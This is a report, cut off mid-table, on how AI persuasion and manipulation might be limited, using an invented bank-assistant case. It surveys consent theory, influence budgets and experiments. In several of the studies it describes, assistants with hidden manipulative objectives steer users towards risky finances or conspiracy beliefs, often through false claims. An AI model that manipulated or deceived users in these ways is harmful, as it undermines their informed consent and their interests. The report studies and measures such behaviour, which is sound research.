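# Limits on AI Persuasion and Influence, and Why They Vary by Context

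## What a limit on AI influence covers

An influence limit is a stated rule about how far, or by what means, an artificial intelligence (AI) system may change what people believe and do. Interest in such rules has grown as people have begun asking chatbots and assistants for advice on money, health and politics. Laboratory studies show that talking to an AI system can measurably shift a person's beliefs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats much of this influence as benign or even beneficial, and many people seek it out by signing up for coaching and tutoring because they want to be pushed. A limit therefore has to identify which influence is worth restricting. That depends largely on whether a person's agreement to something after talking to a machine should count as consent.

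Suppose a woman asks her bank's AI assistant about her savings, which are in an insured deposit account, and forty minutes later agrees to move the money into a fund the bank sells. The bank is the operator, the business that deploys the AI system to its users and gives it instructions. Whether anything went wrong depends on what happened in those forty minutes.

### Forms of influence

The assistant may have compared fees, past returns and the chance of a loss, while she checked the figures and asked about the bad years. That would be rational persuasion, which uses relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine and reject. Or it may have noticed that she feared being poor in old age and returned to that fear whenever she hesitated. That would be manipulation, which works by bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason. This report uses "persuasion" for both, as does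 *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), by El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google. Some philosophers use the word only for the rational kind.

Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. If the assistant told her that deposit insurance would end next month, she might reason well from there and still reach a wrong conclusion. But manipulation does not require a falsehood, since every sentence about old age could be true.

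Coercion openly narrows a person's options until only one makes sense, for instance by threatening to freeze her account unless she invests. El-Sayed and colleagues left physical coercion out of their study because AI systems could not yet carry it out. But an assistant that controls someone's account could make a credible threat without a body.

Nudging, a term from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, means changing the setting of a choice to change its outcome. For example, the bank might tick the fund in advance on the transfer form. People have long disputed whether nudges are manipulative. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) sort nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness in decision-making or correct one. By that test, a nutrition label is not manipulative, while placing salad at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly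 is, though it may be justified.

Defenders of nudging reply that someone has to frame every choice. A surgeon, for example, must mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) answers that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot help bumping into one another, but this does not entitle a man to bump his rival for a job out of the closing doors. By the same reasoning, an assistant has to put some fact first, but this does not entitle it to choose the order for its effect on sales.

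Real conversations mix rational persuasion with manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence and also shames the client's body. A rule that classifies whole conversations as either "rational" or "manipulative" will therefore misclassify many of them.

### What valid consent requires

The bank may move the woman's money only because she agreed. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) recount in *Can AI be Consentful?* that medical ethicists since the 1970s have considered an agreement valid only if the person has the capacity to decide, has adequate information, and chooses voluntarily. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, divides these conditions into finer criteria, which help show where influence does its damage.

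In discussing capacity, Singh distinguishes being mentally fit to decide from actually using one's faculties at the time. An assistant cannot easily make a competent adult incompetent, but it can keep someone who would pass any test of fitness from thinking about a transfer, either by hiding the one relevant fee among twenty irrelevant figures or by pressing on until she is too tired to argue.

On information, Singh again distinguishes between the consenter holding true and complete beliefs and the other party not misleading her. She might never learn that the bank earns a commission on the fund, even though nobody lied. Disclosure is the obvious remedy, and *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) offers some evidence on how well it works. It reports two randomised studies with 2,012 participants and five leading language models, in which chatbots steered shoppers towards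 sponsored products and few participants noticed. In one condition the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products "Sponsored" throughout. When they later explained the whole experiment, the sales rate in that group fell by 5.0 percentage points, almost exactly as much as in groups that had seen no disclosure. If the labels had worked, the later explanation should have changed fewer minds in that group than in the others.

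A choice may not be voluntary even when the person is fully informed. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who is neither convinced nor forced to take a drug, but takes it because the doctor would plainly be upset if they refused. An assistant that someone talks to every evening could create the same awkwardness by sounding hurt. Courts apply a doctrine of undue influence to some human relationships of this sort. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that social cues may work on people who understand exactly what they are dealing with, much as viewers grow attached to film characters they know are invented. In one experiment it cites, people helped a robot for nearly 30% longer when it used a script matched to their cultural background. The paper's argument relies on robots being physically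 present, so it only partly applies to a text chatbot.

A working definition of "consent-relevant influence" is influence that bears on whether a person's agreement to something counts as informed and voluntary. The literature on consent and manipulation has no settled definition of the term. An assistant that gets someone interested in chess has changed her behaviour, but nobody needed her permission for anything. If the same assistant discusses her savings, a medical procedure or a tenancy agreement, it may influence a decision that does require her consent.

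A person can consent to being influenced without consenting to what follows, and vice versa. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour "without their full awareness or consent", which concerns consent to the influence itself. The working definition concerns consent to the result, here the transfer. Someone who tells an assistant to nag her every Friday until she saves £50 has agreed to the pressure in advance, which does much to make the later payment her own choice. Someone who asks an assistant about interest rates has not agreed to be pressured.

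### What makes influence manipulative

Most medical ethicists hold that manipulation undermines consent, but they agree far less on which influences are manipulative. Philosophers developed the main accounts of manipulation with human manipulators in mind, and it is an open question to what extent, if any, current AI systems have intentions. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, asks how to judge cases where a system misleads someone and no identifiable human intention explains it.

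Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, in which the manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a vulnerability, and the target is unaware of this and could not easily discover it. The definition explains why people feel tricked when they find out, but it has trouble accounting for open manipulation. A teenager nagging for a phone hides nothing, and the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is going on. Susser and colleagues suspect that such cases are mostly failed attempts at concealment, which seems unlikely for nagging.

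The word "intentionally" makes the definition hard to apply to the bank's assistant. One solution is to look for the intention in the people behind the system. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-Driven Manipulation* (Sabour and colleagues, 2025) compared an assistant that worked for the user's benefit with one that had a hidden manipulative objective, and with another that also had a set of manipulation strategies drawn from psychology. The hidden objective was enough to steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions on tactics. In such a case, somebody intended the outcome even though nobody chose the specific tactics. Another solution is to define manipulation by its objective instead of by intention. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition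 suits a system with a sales target, but it fits less well when a model has learned to flatter users because they rated flattering answers highly, since no one can identify the objective that the flattery serves.

Robert Noggle's account, first published in 1996, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's mental states fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters, and fear should be in proportion to danger. The account explains what went wrong if the woman ends up terrified that an insured deposit will vanish, whether or not she expected the tactic. It explains charm and peer pressure less well, because she may give in to them without any faulty belief or feeling.

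Supporters of this approach disagree about whose standard counts. If the manipulator must regard the induced state as faulty, an AI without beliefs cannot manipulate anyone. If the state only has to be faulty in fact, a reviewer can check the transcript against the terms of the deposit insurance without considering what the AI believes. The second version is much more practical for a limit on AI, but it needs a reviewer who knows how afraid a person ought to be, which is easier to judge for insured deposits than for a career change or a vote.

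In earlier work, Klenk defended a different idea, that manipulation is a kind of indifference. The manipulator picks whatever means will produce the effect they want, without caring whether those means show the other person any reasons. Nagging fits this definition, and so do many AI systems, because a system can be indifferent in this sense without having a mind. If a developer trains an assistant on completed transfers, the training favours sentences that produce transfers, whether or not they help the customer to think. The objection is that this definition counts too much as manipulation. Such an assistant might give an accurate comparison of fees purely because accurate comparisons produce transfers, and the woman would have received exactly the reasons she needed. A defender can answer that she was lucky, since the same training would replace the comparison with a scare story as soon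 as scare stories worked better. That is a good reason to worry about the assistant, but a weaker reason to call her decision manipulated.

None of these accounts gives developers a complete test. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid having to establish a system's intentions by defining manipulative *outputs*. An output is manipulative if it is likely to change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, does so by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to subvert or degrade the person's decision-making. Developers can test whether an output is likely to have these effects.

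Influence can also be objectionable without being manipulative. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn (2023), in *SHAPE*, collected the reasons philosophers and computer scientists give for calling influence unethical and grouped them under five words:

- **Secrecy:** the person is not fully aware of the intent to influence, or of the means.
- **Harm:** the influence causes damage, such as reduced well-being or unfair treatment.
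- **Agency:** it removes options, attaches costs to them, happens without consent, bypasses reason or is too hard to resist.
- **Privacy:** it relies on personal information used against an assumed understanding, or forms part of mass surveillance.
- **Exogeneity:** it serves somebody else's interests, or gives one group power over another.

The three researchers acknowledge that the groups overlap, but the groups still help identify the objection in a particular case. An assistant that openly recommends the bank's own fund, with honest figures, is not being secretive but could still be criticized for exogeneity. A rule against manipulation would allow the recommendation, so a regulator concerned about the conflict of interest needs a different rule.

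### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done by bypassing someone's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the changed belief or action. Either can occur without the other. If the assistant argues honestly and the market then falls by a third, the woman suffers outcome harm but no process harm. If it frightens her into investing in the fund and the fund doubles, she suffers process harm despite the gain. On their view, rational persuasion carries no process harm as long as the listener can follow the reasons. A correct explanation in jargon she cannot understand counts as manipulation, even though it has the form of an argument.

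They focused on process, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. Advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. AI companies' usage policies also already covered clear outcome harms, such as encouraging self-harm, while process had received less attention. Focusing on process suits consent because an agreement is sound or unsound when someone gives it, before anyone knows the outcome.

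Their paper sorts the ways an AI system can persuade into six mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Examples from El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | flattery, mirroring, agreeing with whatever the user thinks |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | saying "I", simulated feelings, a human name |
| Personalisation | remembering the user, adapting to views or personality |
| Deception and lack of transparency | fake expertise, false identity |
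| Manipulative strategies | fearmongering, gaslighting, threats, social pressure |
| Alteration of the choice environment | defaults, anchoring, decoy options, cherry-picking |

These six do not all cause the same process harm. Personalisation causes little by itself, since fitting a true argument to the listener is part of arguing well, but it makes fearmongering more effective against an anxious person. Rapport causes some, because it opens people to good and bad arguments alike and can suggest feelings that, in the authors' view, the system does not have. A limit that banned all six would also ban most helpful conversation.

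Scholars disagree about whether manipulation always damages autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock argue that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, and that anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it empirically. If they are right, whether the woman's consent was valid depends partly on whether the guilt trip in the transcript had any effect on her. Researchers therefore measure both propensity, which is how often an AI uses manipulative techniques whether or not they work, and efficacy, which is how much it changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group.

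### The four parts of a limit

A complete influence limit specifies a quantity, a measure, a threshold and a response, and the context in which they apply. In an invented example for the bank, the quantity might be the assistant's effect on whether customers give up insured savings. The measure might be the share who do so after talking to it, minus the share who do so after reading a neutral fact sheet. The threshold for a response might be a difference of ten percentage points. The response might be that the assistant stops recommending products and passes the customer to a human adviser. Changing any of these four parts changes the rule, and many published commitments omit at least one. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, expects an organisation to define context-specific criteria separating legitimate influence from unacceptable manipulation, monitor conversations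 against them, and respond with corrective action, design changes or restrictions on use. The framework leaves the criteria, including the threshold, for the organisation to set.

Limits also differ in whether they cap a model's capability or its conduct. A cap on capability concerns what a model *can* do to people in tests. When a model reaches the cap, the developer is usually the one to respond, by adding safeguards or holding back the release. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, which mark capabilities that may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, are of this type. A cap on conduct concerns what the model does in conversation, such as how often it invents a deadline. A model's persuasive ability doesn't determine its conduct, and even an unpersuasive model may try to frighten every customer it talks to.

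A cap on cumulative effect follows one person over time. It is needed because long interactions allow persuasion in steps too small to notice, as El-Sayed and colleagues point out, so a reviewer could pass every reply in a six-month history and miss that a cautious saver had become a gambler. The closest thing to a worked-out proposal comes from Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*. They compare a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy, and call the distance between the two at time *t* the divergence, Δ(*t*). A policy is admissible only if it meets two conditions:

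Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ_max at every step *t*

Here *B* is a total influence budget and δ_max is the most divergence allowed at any one step. If the woman's appetite for financial risk would stay at 20 out of 100 without the assistant, but reaches 22, 24 and 26 over three months with it, the divergences are 2, 4 and 6. These add up to 12, so a budget of 10 rules out the policy even though her risk appetite never rises by more than 2 points in a month.

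The arithmetic also shows two oddities. Kanwal and Tran mean the second condition to limit how fast she changes, but it limits how far she moves from the baseline, because it compares her with the baseline rather than with where she stood a month earlier. With δ_max at 5, a sudden jump of 5 points passes, while a slow drift fails once it reaches 6. The sum also counts old influence again each month, so a single lasting shift of 2 points exceeds a budget of 10 in the sixth month, even though the assistant did nothing further. Both oddities look fixable, the first by limiting the change in Δ from one step to the next.

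The baseline is harder to choose. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the distance measure or the size of the budget, but they suggest that minimal intervention may suit some settings and that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor. The budget counts every change in preferences, however it came about. If the baseline is no advice, an assistant that taught the woman how inflation erodes cash could use up its budget as fast as one that frightened her. The same lesson might use almost none of the budget if the baseline is a good human adviser, provided someone can say what a good adviser would have told her.

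## Measuring how far AI changes beliefs and actions

Researchers cannot observe what a person who talked to an AI would have believed or done without that conversation, so they estimate the AI's effect by comparing groups of similar people. This method works well for estimating the average effect, but it cannot reliably show how much any one person was affected, which is a problem for any limit meant to protect each user individually.

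### The standard experiment

Most experiments on AI persuasion follow the same plan, though many stop after the fourth step:

1. Participants, whom researchers usually recruit and pay through a survey website, rate their agreement with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigns each of them at random to a treatment group or a control group. In a large sample this makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to ask about.
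3. The treatment group has a text conversation with an AI that has instructions to argue for one side. The control group typically chats with an AI about something unrelated, so that the mere experience of chatting cannot explain a difference.
4. Both groups rate the statement again.
5. Participants get a chance to do something that costs them money, effort or privacy, such as signing a real petition.
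6. Weeks or months later, the researchers contact the participants and repeat the questions.

The main result is the average treatment effect. Let Y(1) be the rating a person would give after the persuasive conversation and Y(0) the rating the same person would give after the control conversation. Then:

average treatment effect = the average of Y(1) − Y(0) over everyone in the study

Each participant supplies only one of the two ratings. But because researchers assign the conversations at random, the treatment group's mean minus the control group's mean is a fair estimate of the effect. If the treatment group's mean is 62 and the control group's is 50, the estimated effect is 12 percentage points. Researchers can make the estimate more precise by adjusting for participants' ratings from before the conversation.

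In this literature, a "percentage point" can mean a hundredth of a rating scale or, for a yes-or-no action such as signing, one person in a hundred. An average also does not show how the change is spread across people. An effect of 12 points on a scale could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that one person in eight moved 96 and the rest did not move.

### Effects on opinions

Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, led three of the largest experiments. In the biggest, 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025, varied the model, its training, its persuasive strategy and whether it had personal information about the participant. The average combination moved opinion by 9.4 points. The paper estimated that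 the most persuasive combination would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start.

Personalisation added only about 0.4 points, so banning it would have removed very little of the effect. Asking the model to supply facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals.

One method of training models to persuade also made them more persuasive but less accurate. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.3 points to open-source models' baseline persuasive effect of 7.3 points, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training models to imitate successful past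 conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them detectably more persuasive.

Other changes reduced accuracy far more. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to argue from information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have made it more persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Accuracy more likely fell because a model that has to make a great many claims gets a larger share of them wrong.

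Those models date from spring 2025 or earlier. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones against human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with either a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

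Ordinary people acting as persuaders shifted opinion by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9, the top performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems shifted opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers. Forty-three of the debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

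The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. (The canvassers and debaters were working in text too, and might do better face to face.)

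Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt just as well informed by false claims as by true ones. Adequate information is one of the conditions of valid consent, and a person can leave such a conversation sure that she had it when she did not. The efficacy score does not capture this difference, because a 12-point shift counts the same whether accurate or invented figures produced it.

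### Effects on actions

The bank needs the woman's consent for the transfer, whatever she thinks of the fund. So it matters whether a conversation that changes people's opinions also changes what they do.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether talking to an AI makes people more likely to sign a petition, using 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they completed the process on a separate website, which required them to enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the campaign. Talking to the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

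In the final test of the debater study, participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for seven years. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by an average of 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

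The petition study found no sign that the conversations that change opinions most also produce the most action. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the effect on support for a petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. The information strategy did very well on opinions but came last of eight on signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. The study could have missed a modest correlation, because it had few combinations and they differed little in signatures. But Hackenburg and colleagues also found a plausible reason for the mismatch. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

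If savings work the same way, a customer who is already leaning towards investing is the most likely to act after talking to the assistant, though her opinion of investing may barely change. A limit that tracked only opinions would miss the assistant's effect on her. The hypothetical bank rule avoids this problem because it counts transfers.

However, signing a petition takes little effort, and giving away part of a £1 bonus costs little. None of these experiments shows that a ten-minute chat can persuade someone to move their life savings.

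### How long the effects last

Much of the effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people in the 76,977-person study who had talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained after one month.

In a longer follow-up to the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants in September 2026 to rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The people who had been asked to donate received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

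The 1.9 points that remained are some evidence that people had changed their minds, since someone who was only humouring the researchers would have little reason to keep it up for months. They also suggest that a single conversation has little lasting effect on most people's opinions. These studies did not test what happens when someone talks to the same assistant every week. Even a temporary change in belief can do harm if someone acts on it before it fades.

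### Ordinary use

In all the experiments so far, researchers paid people to have a conversation on a subject the researchers had picked. Outside a study, a persuasive message has to reach someone before it can work. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of both reaching and persuading voters. They estimated that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. They still judged the current threat small, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a political chatbot.

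Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both whether an AI's persuasive messages reach people and whether they change people's views. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group kept the normal assistant for eight weeks. The second group did the same, then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. For the third group, the researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue against each person's existing view of basic income, briefly and at most once per conversation, whenever the subject came up naturally.

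Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a hypothetical ballot proposal by 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Both figures are shares of people whose vote switched, so they look larger than shifts on a rating scale. On the study's five-point scale, the open conversation moved people by about half a point, or 12% of the range, which is close to what the debater study found.

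The covert effect was small partly because the assistant rarely had a chance to raise basic income, which it mentioned in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had come across the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never encountered it.

The arithmetic separates reach from effect. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of meeting at least one such argument by 51 percentage points, and the argument moved those it reached by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary):

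0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035

This matches the effect measured across the whole group, 0.034, apart from rounding. The open conversation produced an effect of 0.36. Reach explains only part of the gap, because even the people who saw the covert argument moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. They had also read much less. Sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

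The comparison is somewhat unfair because participants gave their ratings straight after the open conversation, but often weeks after a covert mention, when some of its effect would have worn off. Among people whose assistant had an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect of a covert argument was about two-fifths that of the open conversation. Velez and colleagues warn against reading cause and effect into that figure, because these people were not a random subset. The researchers had planned a further survey four weeks later to see how long each effect lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

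People in the covert persuasion group were also slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it less during the study. A company could have its assistant argue harder or more often, but more users would probably notice.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that turning persuasive ability into real influence may be harder than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and says that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not carried over to the real world. That is probably true of sweeping changes in public opinion. But detecting an effect of a point or two would require a randomised comparison of thousands of people, so the fact that nobody has noticed one is weak evidence that none exists.

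How much of this applies to the bank depends on who raises the subject. A general assistant has to wait for a chance to mention basic income. The bank's customer raises the subject herself by asking about her savings, and she has her own reasons to keep reading for forty minutes. The paid experiments, where everyone hears the argument, may therefore be the better guide to how often persuasion reaches people at the bank. They are less useful for estimating how strongly it affects them, since people may be more careful with their savings than with an opinion on a policy. An operator setting a limit would need to measure both the reach and the strength of persuasion in its own product.

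### Measuring influence on one person

An experiment on everyday advice shows how much individuals vary. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK choose a practical question, such as whether to start investing, to discuss with GPT-4o. For some participants, the model had a hidden incentive that was harmful to the user, such as promoting risky investments. For others, it had a beneficial hidden incentive or none. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the incentive was harmful.

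On average, people's ratings changed by 15.7 points. This figure isn't directly comparable to the champion debaters' effect because it counts increases and decreases alike, includes people whose model had no hidden incentive, and doesn't adjust for the fact that people rarely put a slider in the same place twice. Once direction is included, the study's figures imply an average shift of only about 3 points. The standard deviation, which measures how far individual changes spread around their average, was about 22 points.

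Spread of this kind determines how many people an experiment needs. Suppose the standard deviation is 15 points. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), and accept a 5% chance of declaring an effect in either direction when there is none (a 5% two-sided test). The number of people needed in each group is then:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the effect to detect. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people:

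| Average effect to detect | People per group, σ = 15 | People per group, σ = 22 (as in Shen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | about 80 |
| 5 points | about 140 | about 300 |
| 2 points | about 880 | about 1,900 |
| 1 point | about 3,500 | about 7,600 |

A limit for each user has to be checked using one person's answers. Suppose the bank set an alarm for any customer whose appetite for risk rose by 15 points after a conversation. With 15 points of noise, the alarm would go off for about one in six customers whom the assistant had not influenced. It would also miss half of the customers whom the assistant had moved by 15 points. Asking the same customer repeatedly would average out some of the noise. But even if all the noise came from random variation in her answers, she would have to answer about 18 times before the conversation and 18 times after it for the bank to detect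 a 10-point change. The bank would still not know whether the change was caused by the assistant or by something else, such as financial news she had read.

Software that reads the transcript does not yet solve the problem. Shen and colleagues tried several existing detectors of deceptive or manipulative language and found that their scores had almost no relation to how much people's ratings changed. They also asked four language models to predict each person's final rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones (between 0.38 and 0.46), but the predictions were off by 14 to 17 points on average. Predicting no change for everybody would have been off by 15.7 points. Today's models are much more capable and may do better, though no model can predict the part of the change that is noise.

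A threshold in points of belief can therefore work for a system and a population of users, but it is almost meaningless for one person. This is a serious problem for budgets that add up one person's changes over time, because a single step might be only 2 points. The bank could instead randomly assign customers to the assistant or the neutral fact sheet and count how many in each group give up insured savings. If 20% did so after the fact sheet and 30% after the assistant, about 290 customers per group would be enough to detect the difference. To protect an individual customer, the bank would have to rely on what it can observe directly, such as what the assistant wrote and what the customer is about to do.

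Group measurements must also be precise, especially when the threshold is low. Velez and colleagues' covert comparison included 2,566 people, but the 95% confidence interval around its 1-point result ran from −1.6 to 3.7. This shows that the assistant stayed under a limit of 10 points, but not that it stayed under a limit of 3.

Averages can also hide a strong effect on a small group. If an assistant moves 2% of a bank's customers by 10 points and doesn't affect the rest, the overall average rises by 0.2 points, which no bank would notice. To find the effect, the bank would have to know in advance which customers to look at, and it would need about 1,800 people in each arm of the experiment to include 36 of those customers.

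## Separating acceptable influence from manipulation

A cap on how far an AI may move people's beliefs can permit a deception while forbidding its correction. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for the theories, 89% of its factual claims were false, and belief rose by an average of 16 points out of 100. When it argued against them, belief fell by 25 points. A 20-point cap on average belief change would therefore have allowed the arguments for the conspiracy theories and blocked the arguments against them.

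### Why the size of the effect is not enough

The best-known AI built to correct false beliefs is DebunkBot, which argues people out of conspiracy theories. In the original experiments, described in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants explained a theory they believed and why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered their reasons with counter-evidence. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

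The journal *Science* later attached a warning to the paper because the researchers had not consistently applied their rules for screening participants, as Phelan explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. In September 2026 the researchers corrected the public dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The number of believers in the main analysis fell from 2,190 to 2,044, and the 20% result stood.

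Later experiments support it. DebunkBot also worked on theories that had only just sprung up after the first assassination attempt on Donald Trump and the killing of Charlie Kirk, according to *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026). To find out why it works, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one feature of the conversation at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 people. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points in the first experiment. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no detectable difference, and neither did telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. But when the researchers told it to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. (The experiment would have reliably caught only the loss of more than half the effect, so smaller differences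 may have gone unnoticed.)

This looks like rational persuasion, though some critics doubt it. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that such trials rarely measure what people think the AI is. Someone who thinks it draws on all available knowledge may simply defer to it. They also read the original transcripts and found that the participants most invested in a theory often resisted, some because they found the chatbot naive.

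Deference probably explains only a small part of the effect. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that people who trusted AI more moved further, but even those with low trust moved 10.7 points more than a control group. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought the AI was human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots succeed despite seeming like AI.

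False evidence can persuade people too. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, a difference that could be due to chance. In a later experiment, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6.

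Because 4.6 points remain, fact-checking alone may not solve the problem. The AI could still pick out suggestive facts and leave out their context, which the researchers call paltering.

### Testing the process

Another approach is to examine how the AI tried to change someone's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) did this with Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the UK, the US and India. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which also uses the method to check its models against a capability threshold (King, 2026, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*).

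Participants in the policy experiments rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum (£1,000 in the UK) between a steady fund and a riskier one, and in the health experiments, they chose between two made-up food supplements. Everyone gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after learning more, and could then act on their view, such as by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

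About a third of the participants learned more by turning over cards on the screen. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five turns. Gemini's instructions always included a hidden goal, such as getting participants to favour a riskier fund. Under "explicit steering", the instructions also required particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they left out these tactics and prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation.

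The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison isolates what a conversation with an AI adds to a biased leaflet. This is a stricter control than the unrelated chats used in most studies of average effects.

To measure propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues. The examples here are invented for the bank's assistant:

| Cue | Meaning | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
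| Appeal to fear | exaggerating a danger or making one up | warning that savers like her end up destitute |
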